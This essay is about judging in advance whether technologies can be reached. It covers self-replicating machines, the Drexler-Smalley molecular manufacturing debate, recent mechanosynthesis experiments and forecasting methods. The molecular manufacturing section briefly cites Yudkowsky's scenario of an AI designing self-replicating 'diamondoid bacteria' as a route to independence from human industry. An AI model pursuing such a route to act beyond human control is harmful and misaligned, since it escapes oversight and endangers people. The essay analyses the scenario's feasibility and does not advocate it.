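How soon machines could replace people depends largely on how quickly they multiply. Cotra asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that a robot was as good as a human body and production was doubling each year, the right thing would be to extrapolate. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has begun. Suppose factories make 10,000 adequate robots in the first year, and that output then grows by a factor g each year. After n years the total is

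10,000 × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

The time to reach Lee's figures of 100 million and a billion is then:

| Output doubles every | Growth factor g | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 7 years | 9 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 13 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 24 years | 31 years |

Reaching 100 million robots within ten years would take a doubling every eight or nine months. But Cotra speaks of millions of bodies, and at one doubling a year, factories would make five million in nine years. At that pace, a tenfold error in the number of robots needed shifts the date by only about three years, so the doubling time matters more.

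These totals include robots that have already broken. If each robot lasted a year, the number of working robots would reach 100 million about a year later than the table shows. If each lasted a week, as in one of Lee's examples, the delay would be nearly seven years, and maintaining 100 million working robots would take more than five billion new ones a year.

People would still be running the mines and factories in this example. In self-replication, the machines make everything they consist of, including the factories. The speed of growth then depends on two times. Let τ be the number of years a set of machines takes to build another complete set, and L the number of years a machine lasts on average. The machines add a share 1/τ to their number each year and lose a share 1/L, so their doubling time is

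T = ln 2 / (1/τ − 1/L)

If machines last ten years on average, the formula gives these results:

| Time to build a copy (τ) | Result | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | doubles every 9 months | 8 years |
| 3 years | doubles every 3 years | 30 years |
| 5 years | doubles every 7 years | 69 years |
| 8 years | doubles every 28 years | 280 years |
| 10 years | constant | never |
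| 12 years | halves every 42 years | never |

Crude methods are therefore more likely to fail for machines that must copy themselves than they were for the first atomic bombs. A state that needed one bomb could accept a plant ten times slower than the best, but machines that copy themselves ten times more slowly may wear out before replacing themselves, in which case their number would fall until none were left.

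To survive without human industry, a machine economy would have to reproduce every component it uses. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* argues that growth in an automated world depends on how quickly the machine economy can copy all its parts. If robots could copy themselves in a year but copying a chip factory took eight, chips would limit growth once the existing stock ran out.

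Living things copy themselves much faster. Some bacteria divide in under an hour. Cotra speculates that AI might one day run inside microscopic machines that replicate within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. With enough food and one doubling an hour, it would take sixty doublings, or two and a half days, to produce a tonne of bacteria.

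### The molecular shortcut

A machine that could copy itself from ordinary materials would need no mines or chip factories, which would remove nearly all the dependencies AI Impacts describes. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI designs "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023) found in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that Yudkowsky apparently coined the phrase, but that it refers to a real field, molecular manufacturing. Cotra and Lee disagree about this route too. Cotra thinks nobody can safely give it a very low probability. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something, but that developing it could take decades.

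Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* traces the idea of molecular manufacturing to K. Eric Drexler, who proposed in 1981 that machines could hold molecules in exact positions so that they react only at chosen points. Researchers now call this basic operation mechanosynthesis. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out the physics of whole factories built on mechanosynthesis. The attraction is speed as well as precision. A part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often, so Drexler expected a factory of such parts to make a million times as much for its weight.

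Living cells are the strongest evidence that something like this is possible. Drexler cited them in his 2003 exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). He noted that molecular machines in biology regularly build more molecular machines, even though heat constantly jostles them. But the factories he proposed use conveyors and positioning arms, and they work without water, cells or enzymes (the proteins that speed up and steer reactions in living things). Cells therefore prove only that wet, soft molecular machines can copy themselves, and Drexler's would be dry and stiff.

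Smalley's first objection, in a 2001 article quoted by the Foresight Institute, was that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". The fingers would be too fat to fit around an atom and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers and that his machines would not need them either. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine only has to position the molecule.

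That answer led Smalley to a better objection. He argued that machines that work like enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. Machines that work without water, he said, need a kind of chemistry that chemists have failed to find for centuries.

Drexler replied that holding molecules in position prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules from meeting in the wrong places. With well-chosen ingredients, he expected a million steps a second, as reliable as switching in a computer. In the letter that closed the exchange, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

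In June 2004, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water. Drexler had a good case against that claim, since chemists already make many things without water, but he had no experiment showing that his own method was reliable.

Congress had meanwhile asked for an official review, and in 2006 the National Research Council concluded that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rate, speed or efficiency such factories would achieve. The factories' parts might be easy to make with the right tools, but those tools did not yet exist. Calculating that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". The council compared the work to Tsiolkovskiy's 1903 paper on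 space rockets and to studies of space elevators made from materials nobody has. This comparison leaves the outcome open, because a rocket reached the Moon 56 years after Tsiolkovskiy's paper but nobody has built a space elevator.

### Eighteen carbon atoms

Progress was slow for the next two decades. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would help overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to build complex structures and make the process parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

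Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty in Nottingham, joined the collaboration. They spent ten months trying to work on diamond and got a few blurred images. Moriarty told titotal that when the microscope's tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. Silicon was much easier because they could restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Calculations about the ideal tool had not revealed this problem. In 2023 titotal judged research on building with diamond to be "fairly dead", but added that a new technique might revive it.

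A new technique did revive mechanosynthesis, though on silicon instead of diamond. Freitas and Merkle had continued their work at a company that a Canadian banknote printer bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The company, now called CBN Nano Technologies, published the method in December 2025 in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues). An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface. The company's version moves a broad, flat piece of silicon over tall molecules standing on a surface. Each molecule acts both as a needle for making images and as a tool that can react with the silicon. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 article in a cryonics newsletter that is sympathetic to Drexler, reports that the first tools removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28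 attempts.

In May 2026 the company added material for the first time. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how it works:

1. The silicon has a coat of hydrogen. The team removes two hydrogen atoms at the target, leaving two reactive spots.
2. The tool holds a pair of carbon atoms, capped with iodine. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes the carbon.
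3. The team lines up the tool with the target, switches the voltage off, and moves the silicon closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to it.
4. As they pull the silicon away, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the carbon stays on the silicon.

The team succeeded in placing a single pair of carbon atoms in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also attached one pair on top of another, making a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest so far. They did all this in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

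It was not clear from theory beforehand whether step 4 would work. Calculations put the carbon's bond to the tool very slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon, suggesting the carbon would tend to stay on the tool. In practice, the bond to the tool usually broke. The National Research Council was right that calculation alone could not predict how reliable such steps would be.

These results refute part of Smalley's case, because a mechanical push can produce the intended reaction most of the time without water or an enzyme. The choice of tool also matters, as Drexler said it would. On bare silicon, the original tool left its carbon behind only 54 per cent of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, shortened the tool's legs and replaced one germanium atom with carbon. The new tool removed a silicon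 atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees above. But Smalley's claim that the list of reactions would be very short still stands for now, since it consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms.

The steps are also far less reliable than a factory needs. At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, ten steps in a row succeed less than half the time. A bacterial ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms, and building something that size two atoms at a time takes 50,000 steps. An even chance of finishing without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in 70,000. Even a hundred successes in a hundred attempts is compatible with an error rate of 3 or 4 per cent. Finding and fixing mistakes would allow a higher error rate per step, and Blue and colleagues have made a start by using a further operation to remove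 stray silicon atoms.

Even at Drexler's speed of a million steps a second, placing two atoms a step, a single tool would need about 800 million years to place the roughly 5 × 10²² atoms in a gram of carbon. A million billion tools would need 25 seconds, but the only practical way to get that many would be for the tools to make more tools.

Nobody has done that yet. Chemists make the present tools by ordinary methods, each tool has to be replaced or reloaded after a transfer, and nothing the tools have built can act as a tool. In 2003 Drexler sketched a staged route in which self-assembling molecules would form simple machines, and each generation of machines would give better control for building the next. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 have made parts of this route more believable, and living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves. But 45 years after Drexler's first proposal,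 nobody has shown how to get from a chain of four carbon atoms to a machine that can copy itself.

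## How to judge in advance whether a technology can be reached

Drexler and Smalley argued about molecular manufacturing for years before anyone had a working tool to test. Most people who judge a technology in advance likewise have only designs, partial experiments and other people's opinions. Several methods can help them, though each can mislead.

### Working backwards from the capability

The most basic method is to start from the capability and ask what it requires, then what each of those things requires, until the list reaches things the actor already has. Drexler calls this backward chaining in the last part of *Nanosystems*, where he works back from a complete molecular factory through smaller, simpler and softer machines towards chemistry that people could already do.

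The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, drew the prerequisites of the Manhattan Project as a diagram of nested boxes. Boxes stacked vertically are all necessary, while boxes side by side are alternatives, so the diagram can represent any combination of "and" and "or". At the top level the project needed the basic physics, a major political commitment and the development work, which could follow either the uranium route or the plutonium route. Ord gave each box one of four grades:

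- Easy: almost every major power could do it in less than a year.
- Medium: some major powers failed, or lost years.
- Hard: it took a concerted effort by the best people in the world over about a year.
- Extreme: it took many years of worldwide science, or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

A diagram like this makes it harder to forget prerequisites that aren't physical, such as government commitment. By Ord's figures, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after its government fully committed as in the three years before.

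The diagram leaves out the order of the steps and how work on one route helps another. It also doesn't show well methods that work only in combination. Ord lists four ways to enrich uranium as alternatives, but admits that one of them doesn't belong in the list, because it could not complete the enrichment alone and was useful only for feeding the others.

A more serious weakness is that Ord drew the diagram 77 years after the event. He based the grades on how long each step had taken and how many national programmes had failed at it, which nobody could have known beforehand. In 1939 nobody had discovered plutonium, so a diagram drawn then would have left out half of the development work. Bethe and Seitz also had the benefit of hindsight when they listed what a country needed in 1946, because one country had already succeeded. A list made before anyone has succeeded will probably miss some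 routes and obstacles.

### Putting numbers on the routes

Suppose a coastal town needs a new water supply within five years. It could drill a borehole, build a desalination plant or lay a pipeline from a lake. Each route has four prerequisites. The borehole, for example, needs underground water, a drilling rig, a permit and electricity for the pumps.

If the prerequisites are independent, the chance that a route works is the product of their probabilities, ∏p. The chance that it fails is 1 − ∏p, and the chance that every route fails is the product of those failures. So the chance that at least one route works is

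1 − ∏(1 − ∏p)

where the inner product covers the prerequisites of one route and the outer product covers the routes. If every prerequisite has a 50 per cent chance, one route has about a 6 per cent chance of working. Three such routes give 18 per cent and ten give 48. Ten routes that each look hopeless can therefore add up to nearly an even bet, which is why refuting one of them proves little.

But the routes are rarely independent. All three of the town's options need electricity, so they all fail if the town can't get it. In the table, every prerequisite has a 50 per cent chance of being met, and the only thing that changes is how many of the four are common to all the routes.

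| Prerequisites shared by all routes | 1 route | 3 routes | 10 routes | Unlimited routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 18% | 48% | 100% |
| One | 6% | 17% | 37% | 50% |
| Two | 6% | 14% | 24% | 25% |

The chance of reaching a technology cannot exceed the chance of obtaining all the prerequisites that every route to it shares. With two shared prerequisites, going from ten routes to a thousand raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point.

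Prerequisites can also depend on a common cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the national government backs the town. Each prerequisite has a 90 per cent chance with its backing and a 10 per cent chance without it. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but now they tend to succeed or fail together. A single route has a 33 per cent chance of working instead of 6, because a town that gets one prerequisite will probably get the rest. With ten routes, the chance that at least one works is 50 per cent, hardly more than before. Ignoring the common cause therefore produces a larger error with one route than with ten.

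The remedy in both cases is to deal with the common factor first. The assessor works out the chance of success with government backing and without it, then averages the two, weighted by how likely the backing is.

### Long chains and good stories

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 per cent.

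*Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this case to explain a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky named. People divide an outcome into many stages, give each a modest probability, multiply the probabilities, and get a tiny number. According to the article, a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver's more likely mistake was to estimate the later stages as if passing the earlier ones would not be evidence of Trump's strength.

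Yudkowsky identified three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages can give too low an estimate. People estimate the probability of each stage on its own, rather than its probability given that all the earlier stages succeeded. They forget other ways to reach the outcome. They also avoid extreme numbers, so they give a nearly certain stage 80 per cent instead of 99, which over ten stages lowers the total from about 90 per cent to about 11.

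Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method at all, and gave the blogger jefftk's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) as an "egregious" example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), jefftk disagreed, replying that he had used conditional probabilities and could see only one serious route to success. He also pointed out that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many website visitors will become customers. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a business can measure each step on thousands of visitors, and someone assessing a new technology usually has no such measurements. jefftk also concedes that it is hard to imagine fully how surprising early successes would change the later odds.

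Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the method to AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16 per cent for cheap enough computing to 95 per cent for avoiding a severe depression, and got a 0.4 per cent chance of such AI by 2043. They warned that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and checked whether they had missed any routes or used unconditional estimates. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reader objected that the steps were correlated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed and said their estimates already allowed for this. For example, their 46 per cent for a huge expansion of chip and power production would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

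They avoided the crudest version of the mistake, but their result is still sensitive to errors in their estimates. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58 per cent. Raising that to 79 per cent would bring the answer to 10 per cent, 25 times as high, and few people can reliably tell a 58 per cent chance from a 79 per cent one. Their lowest estimate, 16 per cent, also depends on a figure for the human brain of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. Raising that estimate to 80 per cent would bring the total to 2 per cent. The judges of the contest they entered considered 10 to 45 per cent plausible, so the other nine steps must also account for some of the difference.

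A detailed story can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an outcome seem too likely. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but can only lower its probability. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, the whole story has only a 35 per cent chance of coming true. A long list of possible routes can also make success seem too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65 per cent. But if the true chance for each route is 2 per cent, the chance that at least one works is only 18 per cent.

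A forecast with few steps can leave out necessary ones. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would read medical scans so well that the profession of radiologist would be gone within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his later explanation that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans, and had not expected hospitals to do more scans as they became cheaper. American regulators have since approved many AI systems for reading scans, so much of the capability did arrive. The profession did not disappear, because that also depended on what else radiologists do and on how many scans hospitals order.

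### Designing with wide margins

Before estimating when someone will build a machine, it helps to know whether it would work. Drexler calls this kind of study exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. The engineer uses only well-established physics to design something that nobody can yet make, then checks whether it would do the job. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his example of space flight. Early in the twentieth century nobody could build a large rocket, but engineers understood how rockets move and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure. That was enough to show that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

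The method depends on wide margins. Suppose tests on tiny samples suggest that a new fibre can carry 10 tonnes, but a full-length cable might carry as little as 4. A design that needs the cable to carry 9 tonnes does little to show that the technology can be reached, but one that needs 2 would still work if the cable were half as strong as the worst estimate. Tsiolkovskiy's conclusion about space rockets held even though he overestimated the exhaust speed, because a heavier rocket could make up the difference.

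Designs with more parts need wider margins. If each of ten parts has an independent 1 per cent chance of falling outside its margin, the whole design has a 10 per cent chance of failing. With a hundred parts, the chance is 63 per cent.

This kind of study gives a lower bound on what is possible, since a better design may exist. It also treats alternatives differently from ordinary science. Farnam Street, a website about ideas and decision-making, quotes Drexler's comparison of engineers with biologists. If biologists have three theories about an animal's ancestry, at least two must be wrong, and a fourth adds to the confusion. But an engineer with three workable designs has three chances of success, and a fourth is welcome. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues for the same reason that a flaw in one design doesn't show that the technology is infeasible. This is true unless the flaw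 comes from something all the designs share.

Exploratory engineering leaves out how to reach the technology it describes. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler's description of it as a study of the "timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to what people will do and when. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Theoretical Applied Science*, calls the work important but warns against confusing it with traditional science or engineering. *Breakthrough Technologies* (Hein, Jankovic and Condat, 2017) describes a remedy that Szabo proposed in a later essay and called a "falsifiable design". He proposed that designers publish a map of the uncertainties in their design, together with a series of experiments that would reduce them one by one. Sceptics could then examine the map and the experiments instead of objecting that nobody can build the machine today, which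 the designer has already admitted.

### From possible to inevitable

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order in which they obtain these capabilities may depend on money and fashion. But general progress in tools and understanding should eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a small effort, or provide an indirect way to get the same result.

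Bostrom names two ways this could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. He also accepts that research might stop.

The conjecture is plausible for capabilities that many people want and that become cheaper to develop over time. It is less plausible for those that need a large, deliberate effort that nobody has a reason to make. No observation can refute it by any particular date, because a capability that has not arrived may still arrive later. Bostrom says that it does not predict the order in which capabilities appear or whether anyone will use them. Like Drexler's law, it does not predict when they will appear.

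### Technology readiness levels

Engineers often use technology readiness levels, a scale that began at NASA, to describe how far a technology has progressed. The scale runs from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real use. It gives different teams a common language and keeps people from mistaking a laboratory demonstration for a product.

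As Hein and colleagues point out, technology readiness levels measure maturity, not feasibility. A technology at level 9 is feasible, but one at level 1 may be impossible or may be an excellent idea that nobody has tried. The scale also doesn't show how long development will take, since moving up one level can take a month or 20 years.

A single rating can also hide differences between actors and between parts. EUV lithography is fully mature at ASML, while the Chinese prototype has not yet made a chip. A system with nine mature parts and one untested part may be only as close to working as the untested part. Other scales, for manufacturing and for whole systems, capture some of these differences.

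Hein and colleagues reconstructed the debates over four technologies to see how people settle whether something is feasible before a prototype exists. Sceptics of the jet engine said that no metal could withstand the heat and stress, and that no compressor could squeeze the incoming air enough. They were right about the metals and compressors they knew, but new alloys and a better compressor then removed both objections.

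The debate over inertial navigation was about physics. An inertial navigator is a sealed box that calculates its position by measuring its own motion, without outside signals. The physicist George Gamow objected that, under Einstein's theory of relativity, nothing inside a closed box can distinguish acceleration from gravity. If the box tilts slightly, it registers part of the Earth's gravity as sideways acceleration. The position error is ½at², where a is the false acceleration and t is the time. A tilt of a tenth of a degree gives a false acceleration of 0.017 metres per second squared, which produces a position error of about 111 kilometres after an hour.

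Gamow's principle was correct, but he had only shown that a box with no other information would get lost. The engineers could use the known shape of the Earth, so their box didn't have to measure gravity from scratch. As it travels, it calculates how far round the globe it has gone, and so how much the direction of "down" must have turned, and keeps itself level. The remaining error is small enough for practical use.

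A readiness level could not have settled the debates over the jet engine and inertial navigation. The jet engine needed better parts, and someone had to notice that the objection to inertial navigation applied to a different task. The EM drive was a proposed spacecraft engine that would push without expelling anything, and only careful experiments could show whether that effect existed.

### The record of past forecasts

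Another check is how well similar forecasts have done. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

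Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

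Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10 per cent is to 20 per cent, not 12.

Other forecasting records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of computer security. Todd's FrontierMath forecast, made in August 2025, was only 32 per cent by the end of 2026. At least one group therefore predicted the rise better than he did, so "almost everyone" is a little too strong.

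Todd's many examples are also less independent than they look. If progress in general speeds up, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. The examples are therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in this period, but weak evidence that they always underestimate new technologies.

The most useful records include every forecast. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. But a success rate means little without some measure of how hard the predictions were, since anyone can score 100 per cent by predicting only what is certain to happen.

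Collections of famous mistakes, such as Clarke's list of "impossible" inventions, have no such denominator. Suppose experts call 1,000 ideas impossible and are wrong about 50. If a writer collects 20 of the 50 and none of the other 950, the experts seem to be always wrong, although they were wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Lists of failed predictions like Hinton's, that something would come "soon", have the same fault. Townhall uses his mistake to argue against regulating AI, but Todd's figures show how easily someone could choose examples to argue the opposite.

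Correct negative verdicts attract less attention. Allyn-Feuer says he wrote in 2013 that the Hyperloop, a proposed train in a vacuum tube, would not work with the planned air bearings and route. He says every company involved later abandoned both. He offers this as one of five examples of his good judgement. He admits that other predictions went less well but doesn't list them, so readers can't calculate his success rate either.

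### What should change an estimate

An observation should change an estimate only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. In odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the technology is reachable ÷ chance if it is not)

Suppose an engineer in the 1930s gives the jet engine a 20 per cent chance of flying within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then a new alloy is tested and keeps its strength at the engine's working temperature. If that result is three times as likely if the engine will fly in time as if it won't, the odds become 3 to 4, a 43 per cent chance.

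Learning whether a shared prerequisite can be met changes the estimate most. If ten routes all need electricity, the town has a 37 per cent chance of getting its water. That chance doubles to 74 per cent if the town secures electricity and falls to zero if it learns that it can't. Adding an eleventh route that also needs electricity raises the original chance by less than two percentage points. Adding one that doesn't need electricity, such as a channel that runs downhill from a reservoir, raises it by about four, even if its four prerequisites are no more likely to be met than the others.

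Success at an early stage should usually raise the estimates for later stages, as it should have for Trump, because it is evidence that the actor is more capable or the problem is easier than the assessor thought. The failure of one design should lower the estimate only slightly if the cause was specific to that design, and much more if every other design would face the same problem.

Once an existence proof has shown that physics allows the technology, an assessor should track how much of the scarce resource the best method needs, how quickly that amount is falling, and how fast supply is growing. The assessor should also watch for changes in who is trying to build it, because a large new budget or the hiring of experienced staff can justify a shorter forecast before any technical result appears.

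Years without success are evidence against a technology only if people were seriously trying. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a technology is reachable, and that if it is, a well-funded team has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years. If the team tries for ten years and fails, the assessor's estimate that the technology is reachable should drop to about 17 per cent. If nobody works on it during those years, the estimate should stay about the same.
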